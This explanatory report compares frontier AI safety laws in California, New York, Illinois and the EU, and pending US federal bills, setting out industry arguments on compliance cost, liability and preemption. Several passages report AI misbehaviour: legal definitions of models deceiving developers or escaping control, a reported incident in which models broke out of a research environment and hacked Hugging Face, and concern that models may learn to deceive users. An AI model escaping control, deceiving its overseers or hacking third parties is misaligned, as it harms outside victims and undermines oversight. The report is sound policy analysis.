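# What the AI industry says about the feasibility and cost of frontier AI rules

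## What the rules require of AI developers

Frontier AI rules are laws for the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, which lawmakers call frontier models. These models can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The rules target rare and severe harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, attacking a power grid or escaping its developer's control. Other laws cover AI's effects on privacy, hiring, copyright and children, and apply to far more companies.

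California, New York and Illinois have all enacted frontier laws since September 2025. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws and describes them all as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The European Union regulates frontier models through a chapter of its AI Act of 2024. The US Congress has passed nothing comparable, but by early December 2026 its members had made three proposals that go well beyond the state laws.

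People on every side of the debate use "guardrails" for very different measures, from posting a safety plan on a website to waiting for government approval before selling a product. A complaint that is fair about approval may be false about publishing a plan, so arguments over cost and feasibility only make sense when they address a specific rule.

### Who counts as a frontier developer

A law for frontier models has to identify them before anyone knows what they can do, so lawmakers in the US and Europe mostly rely on the amount of computation used in training. Training a model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialized chips, and developers know roughly how many before they start. A compute threshold is the number of operations above which a law treats a model as frontier.

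The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the training run and any later fine-tuning or other material changes, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. *California's SB 53*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, explains that the law covers any company that has "trained or initiated the training" of such a model. The law's duties can therefore begin before the company has a model to sell.

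The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers. In California, these are frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A small laboratory owned by a large corporation must therefore count its parent's revenue. A start-up that raises enough money to train a model with more than 10^26 operations but earns little revenue is subject only to the lighter duties. New York and Illinois use nearly the same definitions and thresholds, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), sees a common state model emerging.

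The EU sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. A model above it is presumed to carry "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer may then argue that its model does not belong in the category. The Commission may also add a model below the threshold to the category because of its capabilities or reach. There is no revenue test, so a small company with a large model has the full set of duties.

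Training compute is an imperfect measure of how dangerous a model is. Better training methods let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold can miss models that lawmakers meant to cover. California and the EU both have ways to update their rules. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but the legislature has to act on them. The European Commission can change the EU threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

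The laws also limit which harms count. California defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

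The "single incident" condition excludes harm spread across many separate incidents. If fraudsters used one model to commit a million thefts of $2,000 each, the $2 billion in losses would not meet the definition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, left the condition out. The bill that followed from that draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), restored it with the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion. The EU's concept of systemic risk is much wider and includes serious effects on public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

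### From publishing a plan to limits on development

The lightest rules require developers to publish what they do about severe risks. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it then does to reduce the risk, and how it protects the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft. The framework must also cover risks from models that the developer uses only internally. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk.

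A Senate analysis of the bill from the California Legislature (2025) says the bill also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and protects employees who report violations. Developers have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, even if no one is injured, when the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

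SB 53 lets developers choose their own danger thresholds and precautions instead of setting how safe a model has to be. A developer breaks the law if it fails to publish them, makes false statements about them or departs from them. Lawmakers deliberately limited the bill in this way after the governor vetoed a stricter one, SB 1047, the year before.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, has the same basic design but a shorter reporting deadline. Large developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversees these developers. Published frameworks are the most common element of frontier regulation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of a consensus forming around them, even as governments have turned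 against AI regulation more broadly.

Illinois was the first state to require outside checks on whether AI developers keep their published promises. Under its law, SB 315, large developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) notes that the audits test whether companies comply with their own standards. An auditor can therefore confirm that a developer ran every test it promised to run, even if the promise was weak. New York's legislature had passed a similar audit requirement, but it was dropped from the RAISE Act during negotiations.

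In Illinois, the audit duty for developers begins in 2028, but federal pressure may lead them to hire auditors sooner. Hashim, Irwin and Ford of the newsletter Transformer report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

European law goes beyond disclosure and requires developers to act on the risks they find. The developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The developer must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and keep the model and its hardware secure. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply. Developers that sign it send the Commission's AI Office a safety report on each model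 and generally bring in independent outside evaluators. The code's deadlines for a first incident report range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

In practice, California lets developers decide whether their precautions are good enough and requires them to follow their own plans. In the EU, the European Commission can find a plan inadequate, and it can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that does not comply risks a fine.

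The revised FRONTIER Act would give the US government a comparable power to stop a model. Reps. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original bill on July 23, 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The original already included an emergency power to suspend a model's development or deployment, which the Foundation for American Innovation discusses in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. Trahan has since proposed the revised version, which Obernolte has not yet formally sponsored.

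Hashim and colleagues call the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three federal proposals because it has no binding federal safety standards. Most developers would notice little from day to day, since outside bodies, called independent verification organizations, would do the checking. But the government could still block a model it judged dangerous, and the developer would have had no binding federal standard to consult beforehand.

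Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to wait for officials' approval before releasing its model, whereas under a stopping power the company may release it unless officials step in. Hashim and colleagues call this a full licensing regime that would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law. MONITOR also relies on independent verification organizations for the evaluations, so the wait would depend partly on how many qualified organizations exist and how fast they work.

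Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. The bill, from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any deployment, including internal deployment. A rule that applies only at public release would miss a powerful model that a developer keeps for its own research. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

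Two other parts of the draft have no counterpart in the state laws. One would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Under the draft, the victim of such a break-in could seek to hold the developer responsible even if nobody there had intended it.

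The other part concerns the pace of development. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates advanced models, could require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or to limit the inputs to development, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems build their successors without people directing the work. This is the only measure here that could govern how quickly a company makes better models, since the others govern what it does with a model or says about it.

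### Deadlines, penalties and legal status

| Measure | Main requirement | Deadlines | Penalty or sanction | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Published safety framework, incident reports | Incidents: 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Published safety framework, incident reports | Incidents: 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Enacted; in force January 1, 2027 |
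| Illinois SB 315 | The same, plus a yearly independent audit | Audits from January 1, 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Enacted; in force January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Evaluation, risk mitigation, security | Notice to the Commission: 2 weeks | Up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
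| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verification | None until enacted | Government may block a dangerous model | House bill |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Approval needed for release | No release without approval | Senate bill, announced December 3, 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators, safety standards, possible limits on growth | Most duties 18 months after enactment | Civil penalties, blocked release, liability to third parties | Discussion draft |

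In early December 2026, only the Californian and European rules are in force. The New York and Illinois laws take effect in less than a month. Models that were on the European market before August 2025 must comply by August 2027.

The federal proposals are still far from becoming law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three frontier proposals with formal backing from both parties, but it has only one Republican sponsor. None of the three would preempt (override) stronger state laws, so a company could face federal and state duties at once.

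Even people who like the SAFE AI Act's contents have reason to object to its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider that far too long, given how fast AI is advancing. The delay would give developers time to hire staff and build testing systems, but several generations of models would come out before the measures took effect.

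### What compliance can cost

Compliance cost is everything a developer spends or loses because of a rule, excluding what it would have spent anyway. If a developer already tests its models for dangerous capabilities, a law that requires those tests adds only the cost of doing them differently, more often or with better records. Compliance costs come in five kinds, and the mix varies by rule.

Complying with any of the rules takes staff and paperwork. Developers have to write a safety framework, keep it current, track incidents, train employees and deal with regulators. Much of this work is the same whether a company earns $600 million or $60 billion a year, so it is a bigger burden for smaller companies. That is partly why the state laws have a $500 million revenue threshold.

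Testing and security can be much more expensive. A serious evaluation requires computing time and specialists in fields such as biology or network intrusion. Protecting model weights from a well-funded thief requires equipment and restrictions on the developer's own employees. Auditors' fees add to the expense. These costs grow with the number of models and versions a company has to check.

Delay costs arise when a company has a finished model but cannot yet sell it. SB 53 creates hardly any, because a developer may publish its transparency report on the day of release. A licensing system could create them with every release. If a new model would bring in $10 million a day and approval takes 30 days, the company postpones $300 million in sales and permanently loses any that go to a rival in the meantime. These figures are invented but modest, and under them the delay matters far more than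 the cost of writing any report.

Rules can also expose secrets. A detailed safety report may show competitors how a company trains its models, or show attackers where its defenses are weak. SB 53 lets developers black out trade secrets and security-sensitive passages if they explain the omissions in general terms and keep the full text for five years. Under the European code of practice, developers send their most detailed reports to regulators instead of the public. Redaction would not keep secrets from government evaluators inside a company, who would see unreleased models and internal research. The risk would then depend on how well the government protects that information.

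Liability costs include fines, damages, legal fees and insurance. The state penalties are small for large developers. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large, although California can impose one for each violation. The EU's 3% ceiling would come to $300 million for a company with $10 billion in turnover. In Illinois, only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The SAFE AI Act's liability to third parties would be harder to budget for, because damages normally depend on the size of the harm, which a company cannot know in advance.

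The industry's main objections build on these costs. One is that compliance diverts money and engineers from improving products and adds too little safety to justify it. Another is that some rules call for tests, audits or assurances that nobody yet knows how to provide reliably. Many companies and investors also argue that rules in one country hold back its own developers while foreign rivals, especially in China, carry on. And some critics, including start-ups and developers of open-weight models, warn of regulatory capture, in which the largest companies shape the rules to suit themselves and smaller competitors cannot afford to follow them.

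## The case against regulating AI development

Many opponents of frontier rules want the law to punish people who do harm with a model, but not to regulate how models are built. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has argued this at length. It invests in AI start-ups, which it calls "Little Tech", so it has a financial interest in the outcome. David Sacks, an investor who was White House AI and crypto czar until March 2026, makes much of the same case. So does the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group.

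Opponents of regulating AI development argue that a general-purpose model does harm only when someone puts it to a harmful use, and that existing law already punishes those uses. They also argue that rules written this early will fail to address the real risks, and that when one state writes rules for developers, companies everywhere have to follow them. Sacks adds that he expects approval systems to delay the release of finished models.

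### Harm and use

In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025), the firm's head of AI policy, compares a model to a hammer. The law punishes someone who attacks a person with a hammer, but it does not tell manufacturers how to make one. He says lawmakers treated the internet the same way. They put no duties on the protocols that carry web pages and email, but people who broke the law online were still held liable.

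On this view, rules for developers are an indirect way to prevent harm. a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* calls them a "bank shot" and argues that a government that wants less fraud should prosecute fraudsters, not ask every toolmaker to predict how a fraudster might use the tool. CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) adds that such predictions are impossible. New York's bill at the time required developers to have safeguards against misuse by third parties they did not control, but did not define an appropriate safeguard.

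The hammer comparison works well for fraud but less well for a model that can act by itself. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI then paused parts of its training for two weeks. No customer had misused a product. A defender of a16z's position could reply that OpenAI was the user and should answer for the damage like anyone else. But that would help only after the break-in, and only OpenAI could have taken the precautions that might have prevented it.

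In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that if a model learns during training to deceive people, its users will rarely be able to detect or fix the problem, and may even be the ones deceived.

The claim that harm depends on use can be tested against evidence, and it holds for some harms but not others. No incident can refute the principle behind it, that the state should not restrain people who have not yet hurt anyone. a16z likens preventive duties to policing crimes before they happen, and says that most US law punishes harm afterwards. But there are large exceptions, such as drug makers, which need approval for each product, and nuclear plants, which need operating licenses. Which of these precedents fits AI depends on how bad the worst accident could be and whether anyone could repair the damage.

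### What existing law covers

Perault also argues that the law has no exception for AI. Fraud, discrimination and deceptive trade practices are still illegal when someone uses AI to commit them. He would spend public money on enforcement, for example by giving prosecutors technical training. a16z concedes that this is essential, since liability rules become "paper tigers" if agencies lack the staff and expertise to investigate.

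Legal scholarship supports part of this argument. Ramakrishnan, in a law review article on AI and tort law, writes that the common law of torts will largely govern frontier development until stronger regulation arrives. Tort law lets people sue whoever wrongfully harmed them. Its most general claim is negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. Ball, quoted in Transformer's *OpenAI's descent into slop*, notes that common law applies to AI systems in a way it traditionally has not to internet services, which a federal statute called Section 230 shields from liability.

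But negligence law applies to developers as well as users. A court can ask whether a company trained and tested its model with reasonable care, so existing law regulates development, though only after the fact and case by case.

Sacks prefers product liability to an approval process. In September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown in AI development, Sacks wrote that the companies could slow down if they wished but should stop pretending they needed an approval process that "supersedes product liability" (quoted in Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*). *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he thinks liability and market pressure already discipline them. But a government can combine liability with regulation. From December 9, EU law will treat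 standalone software as a product under strict liability, so a victim will not have to prove negligence, and the AI Act's duties on developers will continue to apply.

The harder problem for this argument is that some of its proponents also want to limit liability. a16z proposes a presumption that users, not developers, are liable for what they prompt a model to produce, unless the developer is clearly at fault. It also suggests that lawmakers consider caps on damages and a cutoff for claims some years after a product's release. It argues that developers who fear ruinous lawsuits will cripple their products or stop publishing open-weight models. OpenAI testified in favor of an Illinois bill that would limit when AI companies are liable even for "critical harm", according to a Wired report excerpted by Currier (2026).

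Each of these limits may be justified, but liability deters a company only to the extent that it expects to pay. Even without a cap, many start-ups could not pay for a catastrophe on the scale that California's law addresses. Liability is therefore a better substitute for safety rules for fraud than for catastrophes.

### The risk of regulating too early

In a16z's January 2026 podcast *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, the firm's speakers argue that lawmakers should wait until they understand AI's marginal risks, meaning the dangers it adds beyond what people could already do without it. They also think rules on development are easy to evade, because a law has to define the systems it covers and, in their view, every past definition of AI now looks silly. R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* argues that government always lags behind companies and ends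 up policing paperwork errors.

In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), a16z also makes this objection on safety grounds, warning that a small developer busy assessing catastrophic risks may neglect routine problems that affect more people. As an example of how quickly technical rules age, the paper cites New York's bill, which legislators had to amend within months to cover distillation, the use of one model to build another.

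The evidence so far supports a16z's argument about definitions better than its argument about risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small 2024 model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the usual compute threshold. This was possible partly because such models improve when they have more time to "think" about a question, which a count of training operations doesn't measure. In a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup*, one speaker calls a law with such a threshold a "time bomb".

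The choice of risks has held up better. California's 2025 law named cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that escape their developer's control. The Hugging Face incident involved both, though on a far smaller scale than the law's definition of catastrophe. Kahn reports that OpenAI also judged that its then unreleased Astra model posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under the company's own safety framework. Sacks, however, said in September 2026 that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026).

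Policymakers who wait for better evidence still need a way to get it. Developers know the most about their own models, and requiring them to publish test results and report incidents is one way to share that information with everyone else. Ball and Ramakrishnan think getting this information out may be the main job of frontier regulation for now. The case for delay is therefore much stronger against detailed technical standards than against disclosure.

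### One state's rules and the Commerce Clause

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between states. Courts have long held that this power also limits the states, even when Congress has passed no law. Perault and Ramaswamy use this limit, known as the dormant Commerce Clause, to argue that many state AI laws may be unconstitutional.

The doctrine stops states from favoring their own businesses over outsiders, but few AI bills do that. a16z relies on two other parts. One restricts laws that control conduct wholly outside the state. In 2025, for example, a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law because it controlled the price of insulin in sales outside the state. The other is a balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a 1970 Supreme Court case. A law fails the test if its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

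The main obstacle for a16z is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, a 2023 Supreme Court case. California had banned the sale of pork from cruelly confined animals, and farmers in other states objected to the cost. The Court upheld the ban. Farmers could convert all their operations, keep a separate herd for California or stop selling there, and they could pass on at least some of the cost to their customers.

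Perault and Ramaswamy reply that AI developers often have none of these choices. Nobody can keep an open-weight model out of New York once it is on the internet. A company cannot raise the price of a free chatbot, or write a safety plan that covers only the risks in one state. They also see little benefit in the rules, since a malicious developer could complete all the required procedures and still release a harmful product.

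Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, told a House subcommittee that AI differs from pig farming, where "a pig is a pig". A farmer who changes the pens still sells the same meat, but a model trained under one state's rules differs from one trained under another's. Frazier (2025) concludes in *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* that, because no laboratory can afford 50 training runs, the strictest states would shape the model everyone gets.

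This would be a serious objection to a state law that dictated how to train a model, but the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly hold developers to their own published plans. One well-written plan could work nationwide. New York also softened its bill after a16z and CCIA attacked it. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million, and the heavier duties now apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which exempts most of Little Tech from them.

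It is unclear how a court would rule. Six of the nine justices in *Ross* wanted to keep the balancing test, and four would have used it to strike down the pork law. A judge would need evidence of compliance costs outside the state and safety benefits within it. Even a complete victory for a16z would stop only state regulation. The firm argues in its paper that Congress should govern the national AI market, and Frazier would give the federal government exclusive control of frontier models, so both positions are compatible with a strict federal law.

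### The "DMV for AI"

Sacks's objection to approval does apply to a federal law. On the social network X in August 2026, Amodei defended Anthropic's support for regulation. Sacks answered that a regulatory agency would be a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state motor vehicle departments that Americans associate with long waits. He wrote that it would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and handicap the US against China.

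Kahn, who reports the exchange, replies that plenty of regulated industries thrive. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, and most people are glad that drivers need licenses. These examples show that regulation and competition can coexist, but they do not address the point about queues. A restaurant's permit lasts for years, while a frontier model is at the frontier for only a few months. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Ball explains that developers earn back much of a model's training cost in that period, before competitors catch up. Each week of waiting therefore leaves a developer less time to recover that cost.

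In early June 2026, Sacks said the Trump administration's new executive order expressly forbade new licensing, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). Ten days later, the administration forced Anthropic to pull its two most powerful models from the market. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was waiting for government approval by the end of the month. A draft White House framework later capped reviews at 30 days, according to SmarterX.

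Sacks was right that requiring approval can delay the release of finished models. The length of the delay depends on how many examiners the government has, how many models they have to check and what happens when a deadline passes. A firm deadline with automatic release would keep the queue short, but it might let through a model that nobody had finished testing. This does not apply to laws like California's, which do not make developers wait for approval.

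Sacks also disagrees with Amodei about who should hold power, and shorter queues would not remove that objection. He wrote that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize".

### Regulating the company instead

Rules on use can be heavier than rules on development. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk plans and impact assessments whenever AI had a material effect on decisions about jobs, loans, insurance and similar matters. Read literally, it might have applied to a company that advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the post. Legislators in at least a dozen states have proposed the same basic framework. A frontier law, by contrast,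 might cover five to ten American companies.

a16z would not defend the Texas bill. It has attacked a similar Colorado law, and by "regulating use" it means enforcing general laws against wrongdoers, not making every business that uses AI fill in forms. Still, a legislator who hears the slogan could easily write the kind of law that a16z dislikes.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company rather than the model or its use. In their example, a law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Spending is easier to measure than training compute, where regulators must decide, for example, whether to count failed training runs or the computing used to generate training data. Regulating the company also covers risks that don't come from any one model, such as a stolen algorithm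 or a disloyal employee.

One proposal is to regulate AI developers like banks. A drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight, so regulators monitor the bank itself. An AI company covered by such a law might report regularly on new capabilities and precautions, and nobody would have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one. The proposal leaves open how strict the duties should be, and they could range from disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants receive.

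In October 2026 Sacks criticized a draft federal bill, which he said Anthropic had written, for setting its threshold at 10^25 operations. But he said some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that in November he put leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the bill's threshold. A $1 billion spending test would address much of his complaint, since few start-ups spend close to that much.

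A law that covered only the biggest spenders would not satisfy CCIA, which objects that small developers can also build influential and risky models. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that if dangerous capabilities became cheap, such a law would miss many of the companies that had them, and they admit they have no very good answer for that case. They think strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They are more confident about investing heavily in defending critical infrastructure.

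## The case for one predictable national rule

Some AI companies accept duties on developers but want the same duties to apply nationwide, with predictable deadlines. OpenAI has set out this position in the most detail. The Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group for leading AI companies, also wants the federal government to write down a formal process for releasing advanced models. These companies disagree with a16z about whether the law should regulate AI development at all, but, like a16z, they don't want each state to regulate it separately.

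### The patchwork argument

Each state can choose its own definition of a frontier model, reporting deadline and regulator. A company that sells nationwide then needs lawyers to compare the laws and staff to file similar reports with several agencies. Reporting one incident to three states in three formats triples the paperwork without making anyone safer.

Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, makes this argument for the company in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. He warns that a patchwork of state rules would be hard for regulators to enforce and would divert money from safety, especially at start-ups. He also thinks states should leave national security decisions and highly technical reviews to federal experts, who can use classified systems.

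Lehane praises California, New York and Illinois for converging on published safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, and he does not consider the existing state laws a patchwork. OpenAI uses the term "reverse federalism" for this process, in which states copy one another until they have a common standard, which Congress then adopts. Lehane worries about the extra provisions that legislators add to win votes, and about states that have yet to act.

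The California and New York laws show how much work a second state's law adds. The Future of Privacy Forum finds that the two laws' core duties largely match.

| Duty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Extra work for a company that already complies in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish and review yearly | Nearly the same | Check one document against both laws |
| Report on each new frontier model | Publish by the day of release | Nearly the same | Very little |
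| Incident report | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours | A faster procedure and a second recipient |
| Ownership and business details | No filing | Filing with the state | Register and keep the filing current |
| Detailed regulations | Legislature must approve new definitions | State regulator can write some rules | Follow the rules and adapt to them |
| Fines | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $3 million for repeat violations | Greater exposure |

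A company can write one framework for both states and use the shorter deadline everywhere, but it still has to track when each deadline starts. California counts from the discovery of an incident, and New York counts from the company's determination that one has occurred. A developer that takes three weeks to decide whether an incident has occurred could therefore be on time in New York and late in California. This is a nuisance, but it costs little compared with testing a model or securing its weights.

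Illinois adds a bigger expense, a yearly audit, but the audit doesn't duplicate an existing safeguard. The patchwork argument therefore applies more to filings and deadlines than to audits. It would be much stronger if New York's regulator wrote rules that conflicted with California's, or if a dozen states each required a different kind of test. Most of the start-ups Lehane mentions earn too little to face the heavier duties.

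### OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on June 2, proposes that Congress turn the state laws into a national minimum, build up CAISI and then preempt state laws on the same risks. Two weeks later, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, responded with a detailed markup, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). The markup argues that most of the proposal depends on tests, definitions and institutions that do not exist yet.

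Developers would have to evaluate their models for severe risks, add safeguards and explain why they consider the remaining risk under control. The risks include cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Khan objects that OpenAI never defines "severe risk" and that researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement. Until researchers agree on one, a regulator could not show that a company had failed to track those two risks.

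Developers would also publish safety frameworks and reports. Khan thinks Congress could enact this part soonest, since it could copy the formats that California and the EU already use. But companies would decide what to redact, and an auditor who checks whether a company follows its own framework would not notice excessive redactions. She suggests that developers file the full text with a regulator and that someone have the power to settle disputes over redactions.

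Few organizations are qualified to carry out the yearly audits of frontier developers, and each would depend for payment on the developer it audits. OpenAI wants CAISI to certify outside assessors and help create a market for them. Khan replies that there are only about five frontier developers, so government staff could assess them directly, which might be quicker and more independent.

On incident reports, she cites a 2022 federal law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report. Open-weight models pose a further problem because their developers cannot see what happens on other people's computers.

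OpenAI also proposes whistleblower protections and security rules for unreleased model weights. Khan considers the whistleblower protections among the easiest rules to write because Congress can copy older statutes. An employee who sued over retaliation would still have to prove that the warning concerned a "severe risk", a term whose meaning is not yet settled.

OpenAI says developers should remain accountable for severe harms and get no blanket protection from lawsuits. Khan calls this "a stance rather than a standard". Congress would have to decide how careful a developer must be, who may sue and whether obeying the safety rules counts as a defense. OpenAI's position on these questions is hard to predict, since it has also testified for an Illinois bill that would limit developers' liability.

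The central proposal is a mandatory CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and the developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set in law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Khan accepts the value of not letting a single government office decide what people may release, but she objects that the check would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. She would prefer a limited extension over automatic permission, because neither disclosure nor a later lawsuit can undo a catastrophe. OpenAI does say the duty should begin only once CAISI has enough experts and equipment, but that could take a long time. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reports that CAISI has an operating budget of $15 million, while the Institute for Progress, a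 think tank, estimates that it needs $84 million a year for the tasks the administration has already given it.

Outside assessors would also examine developers periodically, whether or not a release was due. They would look at models used only inside the company, security, and how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Khan worries that developers would influence what counts as dangerous, because they would supply the measurements and help design the methods.

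In the last part of the blueprint, OpenAI asks the wider government for stricter controls on chip exports, more spending on AI for defense against cyberattacks and disease, and a ban on federal agencies using unevaluated frontier models. It also asks for legal certainty when developers share safety information, which Khan reads as a request for protection from antitrust law. Congress has granted such protection for technical data about cyberattacks, but rivals who discuss when a model is ready for release could end up coordinating their launches.

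The missing parts of the federal framework matter most for preemption. Congress can cancel state laws in a sentence, but CAISI may need years to develop its tests. If Congress canceled the state laws before those tests were ready, developers would face no working rules at either level. OpenAI's text calls for preemption once the federal framework is "in place", so a bill that followed it closely would avoid this gap.

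### The preemption dispute

In July 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The moratorium's supporters had offered almost no federal regulation in exchange. By contrast, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026, would give developers federal duties modeled on the state laws and give CAISI $100 million a year. In return, for three years states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models.

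According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and state attorneys general could still enforce the standards. A California law that requires developers to summarize their training data would lapse. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn the floor for state laws into a federal ceiling.

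In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, opposed the draft but made a good case for a federal law. He argues that states lack the staff and legal powers to run a complex regime for companies based elsewhere. In Illinois, developers will choose and pay their auditors under vague standards, so he expects auditors to compete by being lenient. The Commerce Department could license auditors and revoke bad auditors' licenses. It could also set a minimum quality for safety frameworks, whereas under California's law xAI could comply with a cursory, general description of its precautions.

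OpenAI's Lehane wants a single rule partly because it would mean less legal work, while Bullock wants a federal regulator because it could demand more.

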